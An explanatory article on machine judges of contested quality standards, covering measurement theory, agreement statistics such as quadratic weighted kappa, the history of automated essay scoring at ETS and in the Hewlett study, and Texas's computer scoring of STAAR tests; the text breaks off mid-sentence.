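# Machine judges of subjective quality and the contested standards they fix

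## What a machine judge is and when a standard is contested

A machine judge is a program that gives a score, a label or a preference for a quality on which people can reasonably disagree. Testing agencies use machine judges to score essays, and regulators use them to rate films and games by age. They are also used by websites to flag offensive comments, by dataset builders to pick out attractive images, and by AI companies to reward the answers of systems in training. Some add up a few countable features of a text. Others are neural networks trained on many thousands of human ratings. The newest are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which take written instructions and output a verdict.

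Every machine judge needs a settled standard for what makes one essay better than another or one comment worse. People disagree about what that standard should be, so whoever builds the machine chooses one, often without noticing, because the choice is made through smaller decisions, most of which look technical.

### From a broad concept to a decision

For decades, social scientists have measured concepts that can't be measured directly, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply their procedure to AI systems. It starts with a background concept, the full range of meanings people attach to a word, and narrows it to an explicit definition. That definition is the construct, the quality that a measurement is meant to capture. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Someone has to choose which groups count, then what it means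 to demean them, then which observable signs to look for, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. If the list of signs leaves out common slurs, the measurement won't count them as demeaning.

The next step is to choose people to label examples. Wallach and colleagues weigh up sociolinguists, who are good at spotting the patterns; members of the groups in question, who know what it is like to be the target; and crowdworkers, who are cheap. The labellers also need instructions, which for essays are usually a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels. Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, reprint one for letters to a newspaper about whether computers benefit people, with scores from 1 to 6. A letter that takes a position with inadequate support gets a 3, and one with adequate support gets a 4. The rubric sets no threshold for adequacy, so the raters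 decide letter by letter. Their decisions become the reference labels, the judgments that the machine will learn to reproduce.

When two raters give different scores, someone needs a rule for combining them. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena point out in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* that, in the student essays used by most research on automated essay scoring, the final score is the sum of the two scores for some essay sets and the higher of the two for others. Keeping the higher score is a lenient standard, even though it looks like a clerical choice.

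Then programmers fit a model to the labels. They choose what the model can see and which mistakes it should avoid. Most essay-scoring models minimise the average squared error, and Uto (2026) notes in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that such a model learns to estimate the average score raters would give. A minority of raters can shift that average a little, but the output never shows their view separately. Older programs computed the overall score as a weighted sum of traits such as organisation and grammar, so anyone with access to the weights could see how much each trait counted. The same trade-offs exist in a neural network but are much harder to see.

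The last element is the threshold, the score at which a continuous rating becomes a decision. If a program gives an essay 3.6, the student fails with a pass mark of 4 but passes with a mark of 3.5, even though the program scores essays the same way in both cases. Whoever sets the mark is choosing whether to accept more wrong passes or more wrong fails.

A large language model can work from a rubric in its prompt instead of training on labelled essays, but someone still has to write the rubric and set the threshold. The model also interprets words like "adequate" in ways that nobody on the project chose. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, cite evidence that such models often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions. Wallach and colleagues want designers to write down the construct separately before building anything,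 largely so that people who cannot read code can argue about it.

### Contested standards and errors of measurement

Looking harder would settle some disagreements about quality but not others. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) tried to explain why, beginning with two remarks about a painting. "This picture is painted in oils" might be wrong, because the paint might be tempera, but both parties know what would show it. No test of the paint will help them agree on "This picture is a work of art", because they disagree about what the term "work of art" properly covers.

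Gallie illustrates such a dispute with an invented bowling championship, an example he admits is highly artificial. The game is something like skittles, but it has no points or official judges, and the champions are the side that plays it best. One team emphasizes speed, another direction, and others height, swerve or spin. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team's play has some of each quality, but the teams rank them differently. Each team's supporters call it the true champion and can point to real features of its play as evidence.

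Gallie generalises from this to a set of conditions for a contested concept. The concept must be used to praise an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as the achievement must be open to unpredictable change. Each party must know that the others contest its use of the word, and must have some grasp of their criteria.

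An obvious objection is that the teams are playing two different games, fast bowling and straight bowling, and only disagree about a word. Gallie replies that they all learned from the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play every side accepts as the way to do it, and that their rivalry plausibly keeps that achievement alive and improving. This reply fits rival Christian churches, which share an exemplar, better than it fits art, which he concedes has had several independent traditions.

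A contested standard is a standard of quality or acceptability that informed people dispute when no fact would settle the dispute. It is a looser idea than Gallie's concept because it needs no common ancestor. Gallie remarks that a quantitative system for awarding his championship would be difficult, if not impossible, to operate, since there is no general principle for weighing speed against direction. A machine judge is such a system, and it always returns a number because its makers, or its raters collectively, have fixed how much each quality counts relative to the others.

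A contested standard is different from plain error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of a person's height. Any one reading with a ruler may be off, but if the ruler is not biased, the average of many readings converges on the true height. Measuring height still requires assumptions, such as whether shoes count, and errors can be systematic. On dating websites, for example, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. But the person has a true height, and a better instrument would get closer to it.

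Researchers on essay scoring use the same equation. In Uto's notation,

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives to essay $i$, $T_i$ is the essay's "true score", and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error, from causes such as fatigue, misunderstanding and carelessness. The trouble is in $T$. Uto describes it as the expected score over a population of raters. At the testing organisation ETS, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, likewise define it as the expected human rating. Now suppose half of the qualified raters give a plain, well-evidenced essay a 6, and the other half, who care more about style, give it a 2. The true score is 4, which none of them would give, and the equation books a principled disagreement as an error of two points on each side.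 Recruit more of the stylists and the "truth" goes down. Nobody gets shorter when the clinic buys a different ruler.

Raters get tired, so any set of labels contains both error and disagreement about what matters. A rough way to separate the two is to clarify the instructions and have people reread slowly, which should reduce the error but leave the disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach similarly distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed understanding of a concept, which are about modelling, from disputes over which understanding to measure, which are about values. They object to conducting disputes about values in mathematical terms, because the people affected cannot easily join in.

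### Measuring agreement

Builders mostly check a machine judge by comparing its scores with human ones. The simplest statistic is exact agreement, which the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* defines as the percentage of responses on which two raters give the same score. It doesn't account for how far apart differing scores are or for agreement by chance. If nearly every essay in a batch deserves a 3, a program that always answers 3 will have very high exact agreement.

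Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, deals with both problems. *DSBench* (2024) reproduces the rules of an essay-scoring competition that used it, and the calculation there comes to this:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k} (h_k - m_k)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} (h_k - m_l)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of essays, $h_k$ is the human's score for essay $k$, and $m_k$ is the machine's. The numerator adds up the squared gaps between the two scores for each essay. The denominator pairs every human score with every machine score to give the total expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Because the gaps are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss.

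An invented example with five essays on a scale of 1 to 5 shows the effect:

| Essay | Human | Machine A | Squared gap | Machine B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total observed | | | 2 | | 8 |
| Total expected by chance | | | 14 | | 12 |
| Exact agreement | | 60% | | 60% | |
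| QWK | | 0.86 | | 0.33 | |

The chance totals come from pairing every human score with every machine score, adding up the 25 squared gaps and dividing by five. (The competition's rules also divide each squared gap by a constant that depends on the number of score levels, but it cancels because it is in both the numerator and the denominator.) Both machines match the human on three of the five essays, but Machine A never misses by more than one point.

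*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that a language-model judge matched the consensus of five experts exactly on only 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.84. Agreement among the experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, and the paper cites this as support for using its judges at scale.

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a common convention that counts values from 0.60 as substantial agreement and values from 0.80 as almost perfect. Test makers often require at least 0.70. Casabianca and colleagues explain that at this value the machine's scores account for roughly half of the variation in the human scores, since 0.70 squared is about a half.

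These cut-offs are less reliable than they look. Doewes and colleagues take three essays that one rater scores 1, 2, 3 and another scores 2, 1, 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both raters' top score changes from 3 to 4, QWK rises to almost 0.79, even though they still agree and disagree on the same essays. In their experiments on real essays, one model scored 0.66 when the reference label was the mean of two raters' scores and 0.74 when it was the sum, so it passed the 0.70 cut-off without any rater changing a score. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a QWK of 0.86 on which the automated scores had only a quarter less error than guessing the average every time. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, find that QWK can also mislead when the dataset is small or most essays get the same few scores.

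### What agreement with human raters can prove

A machine can agree with human scores better than humans agree with each other, even without better judgment, because it is usually compared with the average of two raters' scores. Each rater's scores contain noise, and averaging cancels some of it. In one of Uto's simulations, with scores from 0 to 10 and quite noisy raters, the two raters reached a QWK of 0.68 with each other. A perfect predictor of the true score, which is the average score that population of raters would give, reached 0.89 against the two raters' average.

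A second panel that prizes daring, where the earlier rater prized order, might score the same five essays 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The squared gaps for Machine A would then total 26 against the same 14 expected by chance, and its QWK would be −0.86, even though neither the machine nor the essays had changed. QWK measures how well a machine copies a given set of people, but it can't be used to decide which set to copy.

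Measurement theorists describe this as the difference between reliability and validity. Jacobs and Wallach quote a short version, in which reliability is whether a measurement can be repeated and validity is whether it is right. The measure that scored a New York teacher's effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next was unreliable. A lack of validity can be much harder to notice. Some American health systems used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the software predicted future costs as a stand-in for need. Because Black patients had incurred very different costs from white patients with comparable needs, the software could have predicted costs exactly and still selected the wrong patients. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

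When a standard is contested, the usual check on validity is circular. Researchers show that a new measure correlates with one already validated, and for machine judges that older measure is human judgment. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human judgments may never have been validated. They trace the use of a popular set of human ratings of summaries, for which raters had to judge the fluency of each sentence on a scale of 1 to 5. Later papers that tested language models against those ratings changed the definition of fluency or left it out, and some also changed the scale, so a correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones is hard to interpret. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns more generally against the tendency to assume validity when diverse raters agree under clear rules.

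Agreement with human raters is still useful. If a school board has openly adopted a rubric and trained its raters in it, the board wants a machine to copy those raters faithfully, and a low QWK would be a good reason to reject the machine. But the case for the standard then rests on the board's decision and the reasons behind it.

### Drift, lock-in and value lock-in

Drift is a change over time in the gap between the standard a machine applies and the standard people hold. Engineers may retrain the program or replace part of it, or people may come to care about different things, as one would expect from Gallie's remark about unpredictable change. So a program that nobody has touched for years can still drift. Checking it against its original reference labels will not reveal this, because those labels record what people thought at the time. That requires new labels from people now, and the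 results still need interpreting. Jacobs and Wallach note that when a measurement changes between two dates, either the instrument is unreliable or the thing itself has changed, as when adults get shorter with age. The labels may also differ because the new raters are different people from the old ones.

Lock-in is the state in which a standard stays in force because changing it has become costly, whether or not people still endorse it. The idea comes from the economics of technology, where the best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout won through the spread of touch typing and not through its merits. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, sets out David's three conditions for lock-in and illustrates them with railways. First, the parts of the system have to fit together, as trains have to fit the track.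 Second, a common choice becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, so builders of new lines use the same gauge as neighbouring lines even when engineers would prefer another. Third, the investment is hard to undo. Economists call such a process path-dependent because its outcome depends on early events, which may be accidents. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of competing technologies, as SFI Press describes it, showed that a market with these features can settle on the worse technology.

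Whether QWERTY is worse than other layouts remains in dispute. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that the layout and its foreign variants met their users' needs highly efficiently. The dispute matters for any claim of lock-in because a standard can also last for decades if people continue to like it, so long survival is weak evidence of lock-in. Stronger evidence would be that users want something else but find switching too difficult or expensive.

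Value lock-in is a much bigger claim. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. *What is lock-in* paraphrases his definition of value lock-in as one ideology or value system, or one set of them, taking control of an area or the whole world and persisting for an extremely long time. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry reserves the term for a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be altered at all. MacAskill's argument depends on the claim that history shows a pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity, which the critique *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) counts among his contentious claims.

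Ordinary lock-in can in principle be ended by paying to switch. In value lock-in, rivals have lost the power to displace the ruling values, and there may be nobody left who wants to. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's reasoning that a world which had converged on a single value system would face much less pressure to change it. A school district stuck with an essay-scoring program is only in ordinary lock-in. It could buy a different program next year if it found the money, and its teachers would still be there to complain about the old one.

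## Essay scoring from the first program to the large admissions tests

### How much readers disagree

Before anyone scored essays by machine, researchers at ETS measured how much educated people agree about student writing. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 distinguished readers, who sorted them into nine grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. Nobody trained the readers, and their instructions were to use whatever "hunches, intuitions, or preferences" they normally used and not to assume that the researchers wanted anything in particular (reprinted in Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, 2020).

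Of the 300 papers, 94% received seven, eight or all nine of the possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. Having 53 readers partly explains this spread, because a single unusual reader can add another grade to a paper. But the number of readers doesn't explain the low median correlation between two readers, which was 0.31. One reader's grades therefore typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in another's.

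Diederich and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the disagreement. They correlated every reader's grades with every other reader's and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of readers who graded alike. They found five groups, which they called schools of thought, and worked out what each cared about most from the readers' brief comments on what they liked and disliked. One group cared most about ideas, including their clarity and development. Another focused on form, which covered organisation and coherence, and a third on flavour, a mixture of style, originality and sincerity. A fourth focused on mechanics, such as punctuation and grammar, and the fifth on wording.

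The schools resemble Gallie's bowling teams, because each could point to real merits in the papers it preferred. But they account for only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from the preferences of single readers. When each reader grades each paper only once, these two sources can't be separated, so it is hard to say how much of that variation was disagreement about writing. The readers also shared a substantial core of agreement on the general merit of the papers.

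### Rubrics and trained readers

Diederich and colleagues offered their study as a step towards closer agreement in college admissions. Diederich later turned the factors into a scale with eight criteria. A teacher rates a paper from 1 to 5 on each criterion, multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results, so anyone who uses the scale accepts its fixed weighting of ideas against mechanics.

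Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, writes that the scale was popular with researchers for more than two decades and that several specialists, including Haswell, criticised the 1961 study as reductive. Haswell now thinks Diederich got "a bum rap". The scale was meant to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences. Diederich had once written "to hell with" the whole system of marks, and it was other people who used the scale to grade papers.

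General criteria of this kind grew into the rubrics of the large tests. In the GRE, the American test for admission to graduate school, candidates write an essay taking a position on an issue. A top score requires a clear and insightful position, compelling reasons or examples, a well-organised analysis, effective vocabulary with varied sentences, and command of standard written English. These criteria cover the concerns of four of the five schools. They don't include sincerity, or originality unless "insightful" covers it.

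ETS trains and certifies its readers in the rubric, and the training seems to work. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises a study by Donald Powers and others at ETS in which two trained readers' scores correlated at 0.85 on issue essays and 0.83 on argument essays, the other GRE task, where candidates assess somebody else's reasoning. The two scores were equal or one point apart 99% of the time. In a larger set of GRE essays the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. The essays and the grading scale differed from those of 1961, so the comparison with 0.31 is rough, but the gap is large. Both groups of readers followed their instructions, which were to use their own tastes in Diederich's study and a rubric at ETS.

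Another result from the Powers study suggests that the agreement was mostly limited to people ETS had trained. About 1,700 prospective graduate students from 26 colleges and universities each wrote two GRE essays and handed in papers from their courses. When trained readers graded the course papers, their grades correlated at 0.38 with the students' GRE essay scores from two readers. The grades that professors had given the same papers correlated with those scores at only 0.16. A lower correlation is to be expected, because professors also grade for knowledge of the subject and have no common scale across courses. Still, students' GRE essay scores were a poor guide to the grades professors gave their papers.

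### Ellis Page's program

The educational psychologist Ellis Page published the first results of a program called Project Essay Grade in 1966. Page did not try to program a reader's judgment, because he thought nobody could describe it well enough. People readily explained how they judged essays, but "the fuzziness and inutility of their thinking" became evident when anyone tried to translate it into code. Page therefore distinguished the true qualities of an essay, or "trins", from "proxes", which are measurable approximations to them. For example, good diction is a trin, and the rarity of a writer's words can serve as a prox for it, because someone with a large vocabulary is more likely to find the right word.

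The method starts with human grades. Page had 276 essays by high school students, and the average human grade for each was its reference label. The computer measured 32 proxes in every essay. Page then used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which the proxes best reproduce the grades. The predicted score of an essay is

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{32}x_{32}$$

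where each $x$ is a measured prox, each $b$ after the first is its weight, and $b_0$ is a constant that sets the general level. Regression picks the values of $b$ that give the smallest total squared error. Once the weights exist, the program can measure a new essay, apply them and output a score with no reader involved.

After a statistical adjustment, Page's predictions correlated at 0.65 with the average human grade and so accounted for about 42% of its variation. An adjustment was sensible because a formula with 32 weights, fitted to fewer than nine essays per weight, will partly fit chance patterns in its sample.

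The weights in this procedure need not make sense as a theory of writing. If essays with rare words tend to get high grades, the procedure gives rare words a positive weight, whether the readers admired the words or something else the same students did well.

Page raised two obvious objections in the same paper. A shrewd student might just put in the proxes, and the computer might overlook a gifted student who was offbeat and original. He answered the second by saying that an average human reader might serve such a student no better, since people disagree about what is original. That is a fair defence of the machine against a single reader picked at random. It is weaker against several readers, because one of them may belong to the flavour school.

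Writing teachers dismissed the program as misguided and trivial, according to Haswell in *Automatons and Automated Scoring*, and as late as 1993 one of their computer experts wrote that no high school or college graded essays by computer. Commercial programs arrived that same decade. Haswell argues that teachers had no obvious defence against them, because they had complained about the drudgery of marking for a century and had tried to make their own marking faster and more objective, which was what the companies now offered to do. Page had hoped to relieve the English teacher, "that brave and harried soul". Arthur Daigon, also writing in 1966, predicted more accurately that the first practical uses would be in tests that students never get back.

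### Two readers and one set of weights

An invented example shows how regression handles a disagreement like the one of 1961. Reader A gives ideas a weight of 0.8 and mechanics 0.2, and Reader B does the reverse. Essay 1 has strong ideas (6) and poor mechanics (2), so Reader A gives it a score of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

| Essay | Ideas | Mechanics | Reader A | Reader B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
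| 1 | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

With only the first two essays, Reader A prefers Essay 1 and Reader B prefers Essay 2. A machine fitted to the readers' mean scores weights ideas and mechanics at 0.5 each, as neither reader does, and ranks Essay 2 first. When the third essay is added, Reader A still ranks Essay 1 first, but Reader B now ranks Essay 3 first. The machine still ranks Essay 2 first, although it is no longer either reader's first choice.

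If both readers prefer one essay to another, the machine also ranks it higher, because its mean score is higher. A panel of these two readers would arrive at the same ranking, but the machine's labels no longer show when the readers disagreed. When ETS relied on two readers for each GRE essay, it called in a third whenever the two differed by more than a point. Essays 1 and 3 would both have gone to a third reader, because the readers' scores for each differ by 2.4 points. The machine's reference label for both is 4.0, the same as for an essay that everyone found middling.

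Like the "true score", the weights depend on who is on the panel. If a second reader with A's tastes joins, the average weights become 0.6 for ideas and 0.4 for mechanics. Essay 1 then scores 4.4 and Essay 2 scores 4.2, so their order reverses even though no reader's preferences have changed. This is harder to see in practice because real readers don't have exact weights in their heads and real programs measure proxes instead of ideas.

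### E-rater

ETS developed its own program, e-rater, in the 1990s and first used it publicly to score essays on the GMAT, a business school admissions test. It added e-rater to GRE scoring in 2008. The version that Wendler and Bridgeman describe has 11 features. Together, the features for grammar, usage, mechanics and style detect more than 30 types of error, such as misspellings and verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Others measure organisation, development, vocabulary complexity and the correct use of prepositions and common word combinations. The remaining two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same question.

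Like Page, ETS sets the weights by regression on human scores, but it uses far more essays. It had to decide whether to fit separate weights for each essay question or one set for all. Yigal Attali and two ETS colleagues compared the two approaches on up to 3,000 essays for each of 252 GRE questions, and on about 205,000 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The single set of weights left out the two features that measure topic-specific vocabulary. The table gives the correlations with a first reader's scores.

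| Essay type | Second reader | E-rater, one set of weights | E-rater, separate weights and topic vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE issue | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GRE argument | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| TOEFL | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Leaving out the topic vocabulary made the scoring hardly any worse. ETS chose the single set for the GRE, largely because it doesn't need refitting for each new question. Attali and colleagues also concluded that the human readers had not given much weight to content, although the test's rubric begins with an insightful position and compelling reasons. The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because the two features they dropped only compare vocabulary. A reader might care a great deal about reasoning and still give scores that a grammar checker can predict, if the candidates who reason well also write correctly.

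Defenders of e-rater rely on that proviso. Wendler and Bridgeman cite the argument that the ability to produce text is related to the ability to deal with complex issues, which is why scores based largely on form agree so well with scores from readers who also consider content. E-rater therefore reproduces the readers' standard through a correlation among the people who took the test, and it will misjudge people whose form is much better or worse than their content.

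The Powers study used an earlier version of e-rater, whose scores correlated at 0.24 with trained readers' grades on the students' course papers. The scores a single reader gave the students' GRE essays correlated with those grades at 0.31, and the combined scores of a reader and e-rater at 0.33. E-rater was therefore a weaker guide than one reader to how students wrote elsewhere, but combining the two was slightly better than using the reader alone.

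### Scores by country and ethnic group

Before e-rater went into use on the GRE, ETS tested it on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. ETS required a correlation and a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.70 with human scores, and neither figure could be more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human readers. The average machine score also had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score. Overall, e-rater passed easily. On issue essays, the average machine and human scores differed by 0.01 standard deviations.

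ETS's limit for the gap between e-rater's scores and readers' scores was 0.10 standard deviations for any group, but the gap was larger for some groups. On some issue questions, e-rater scored candidates in China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than readers did. On argument essays, it scored African American candidates as much as 0.18 standard deviations lower.

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) compared scores by gender, ethnicity and country, and found almost identical averages for most groups but the same exceptions. On issue essays from mainland China, e-rater averaged 3.74 and the readers 3.29. On argument essays by African American candidates, e-rater averaged 3.1 and the readers 3.3. Yet on issue essays, e-rater predicted a reader's scores better than a second reader did in every American gender and ethnic group they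 examined. Both findings can be true because a constant shift in a group's scores, such as an extra half point on every essay from one country, doesn't change the correlation between the program and the readers within that group.

Taiwan did not show the gap, although it shares a language with mainland China, so Bridgeman and colleagues suspected the coaching schools. Some mainland schools encouraged candidates to memorise long stretches of generic, grammatically correct text, which readers mark down as off the topic and e-rater did not recognise. It fits this explanation that the gap was smaller on argument essays, where stock passages are harder to work in. But The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater also inflated TOEFL scores for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, so coaching on the mainland can't be the whole story. (In a later test that the same article covers,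 ChatGPT was biased against Asian Americans.)

If the explanation by memorised text is right, the China gap was an error, since no rubric rewards reciting. The gap for African American candidates is harder to interpret. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) cites research in which typical readers undervalued essays in non-standard English even when the answers were as good. A machine trained on such readers' scores would learn to do the same. But in this case the human readers gave higher scores than e-rater did. Comparing the scores cannot show whether the readers saw merit that e-rater missed or made allowances that the rubric did not ask for, so somebody still has to decide which scores are right.

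ETS avoided the question by keeping e-rater's score out of the candidate's GRE score. One reader scored each essay, and that score stood if e-rater's was within half a point of it. Otherwise, a second reader scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Under this rule, no group's average crossed the limit. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one reader, which would still cost considerably less than paying two readers for every essay.

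The rule made scores slightly less consistent. Brent Bridgeman had tested several scoring arrangements on 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. He compared each person's score under each arrangement on one occasion with the score from two readers per essay on the other. The scores were within half a point of each other for 76.6% of people with two readers per essay, 72.9% with one reader, and 75.5% with one reader checked by e-rater. Averaging the reader's score with e-rater's gave the highest figure, 77.7%, but ETS decided against averaging because it had concluded that, given the essays from China, this could introduce serious bias.

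The machine still had some influence because it determined which essays were read a second time. An essay was more likely to go to another reader if the first reader valued something that e-rater could not measure, and any change in the score then came from a person.

### The Hewlett study of 2012

American states were planning new school tests with more writing, and in 2012 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation paid for a trial of the available scoring programs. Nine programs, eight of them commercial, scored eight sets of essays by school students. A public competition offered outside programmers $100,000 in prizes for the same task. The competition's essays, including the letters about computers described earlier, became the standard material for later research, such as the work by Doewes and colleagues.

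Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, presented the results for the nine programs in April 2012. In its press release, the university reported "virtually identical levels of accuracy" between people and software, and newspapers repeated the claim. Perelman (2024), in a critique that first appeared in 2013, disputes that the study supported this claim.

According to Aull, Les Perelman's first complaint was that the study never defined writing ability. Perelman argued that nobody can judge whether a measurement is valid without an explicit definition of what it measures. Some tasks required students to read and use a passage while others did not, yet the study compared human and machine scores in the same way on all of them. His second complaint was that the study rounded the machines' scores to whole numbers in ways that favoured the machines.

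Some of the essay sets used the higher of two readers' scores as the official score, and this lenient rule could also bias a comparison in the machine's favor. Suppose each reader is equally likely, independently, to give a borderline essay a 3 or a 4. The two readers will agree half the time. The official score will be 4 unless both give a 3, which happens a quarter of the time, so a machine that always gives such essays a 4 will match the official score 75% of the time. Comparing that 75% with the readers' 50% would make the machine seem more accurate than the readers, when it had only learned the rule for combining their scores.

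On exams like the GRE, programs of that period reproduced trained readers' scores about as well as another trained reader could. The dispute was over how much further that claim could be extended. It had practical consequences because the paper went to the two large groups of states designing the new tests.

### Essays written to fool the machine

*Stumping e-rater*, a study that Powers and others at ETS published in 2001, tested Page's worry about the shrewd student. The researchers invited students, linguistics professors and writing assessment specialists to trick the program, and explained how it worked, including which cue words it looked for. They asked each participant to write some essays that would score higher than they deserved and some that would score lower. Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays, which e-rater and two trained readers then scored.

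The writers predicted that e-rater would score 30 essays too high and were right about 26. Eight of those scored two or more points above the human readers' average on a six-point scale. The most effective trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay still used complex sentences and relevant vocabulary. Writing a good essay that e-rater would underrate was harder. The writers succeeded in 10 of 24 attempts, and never by more than two points.

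The two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 on these essays, while e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at 0.42 and 0.37, far below its results on ordinary essays. Much of e-rater's agreement with the readers disappeared when the writers separated the proxes from the qualities they stood for. The study was small and its participants had inside information, so it does not show how often real candidates would try the same thing.

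ETS responded with filters. One type catches essays that share little vocabulary with the question, and another catches repetition. In testing before the GRE adopted e-rater, the filters stopped 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that readers had scored zero. ETS also built software to detect text that closely resembles another candidate's. *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* describes a tool that detects "shell" language, the all-purpose phrases that can lengthen an essay without adding to its argument. The paper also describes the tool's trial on more than 200,000 GRE essays.

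But the filters came after the tricks they were meant to catch. In 2014 Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard built the BABEL generator, a program that takes a few keywords and produces grammatical nonsense with impressive vocabulary. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. ETS researchers later wrote a filter to catch these essays too. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, who work at ETS, call this a cat-and-mouse game and concede that developers can never anticipate every strategy.

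ETS's main reply to the nonsense objection predates BABEL. In a 2005 article that Wendler and Bridgeman reprint in summary, William Monaghan and Brent Bridgeman agreed that clever nonsense can fool such systems. But they wrote that the objection assumes no human reader is involved, and that a reader would notice the nonsense. This is a good answer for the GRE, where a person reads every essay and the machine's score never counts, but not for a test like the Pearson Test of English, where the program alone scored the essays, according to Beigman Klebanov and Madnani.

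## Computer scoring of written answers in the Texas state tests

Texas relies more heavily on its scoring engine than ETS did on e-rater for the GRE, where a person read every essay. On the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which children take from third grade into high school, the engine alone scores nearly three-quarters of the written answers. A low score can put a student in a remedial class. The state also grades schools and districts from A to F, largely on these tests. According to The Texas Tribune, five failing years in a row at one campus can lead to a state takeover of the district.

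### The redesign of 2023

In 2023 the Texas Education Agency cut back the multiple-choice questions on its state tests and added an essay in every grade. The San Antonio Report describes a sevenfold increase in written-answer questions, which was the agency's reason for adopting computer scoring. People scored the first redesigned tests that spring, and a computer took over most of the scoring in December.

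*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) cites an agency spokesperson as saying that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. About 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, according to *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026), a longer reprint of Menchaca's article. On these figures, computer scoring saves roughly $5 or $6 per student. The state hired about 6,000 human scorers in 2023 and about 2,000 in 2024, according to an earlier Tribune report relayed by downes.ca.

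### From the rubric to a score

The agency approves the rubric, which has two parts for essays: up to 3 points for the development and organisation of ideas, and up to 2 for language conventions such as grammar and spelling. When people score an essay, two readers work separately and the agency adds their scores, so the maximum is 10. If the readers differ by more than a point on either part, an expert reader's score for that part is doubled and replaces theirs.

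Teachers help decide how the rubric is applied. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes meetings at which educators review answers from a trial of each new question. They pick "anchor" answers that clearly illustrate each score and agree on the reasons. Human scorers then study the anchors and must pass a qualifying round. But the teachers work within settled criteria, since nobody edits the rubric after a question's trial, according to slides from the Texas Education Agency (2023).

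The engine learns from answers that people have already scored. Cambium Assessment, the company that runs it, measures features of each answer's grammar, spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with features of its meaning. For each part of the essay rubric, Cambium fits one model to predict the first reader's score and another to predict the second's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine combines them into probabilities for the total. The chance of a total of 2, for example, is

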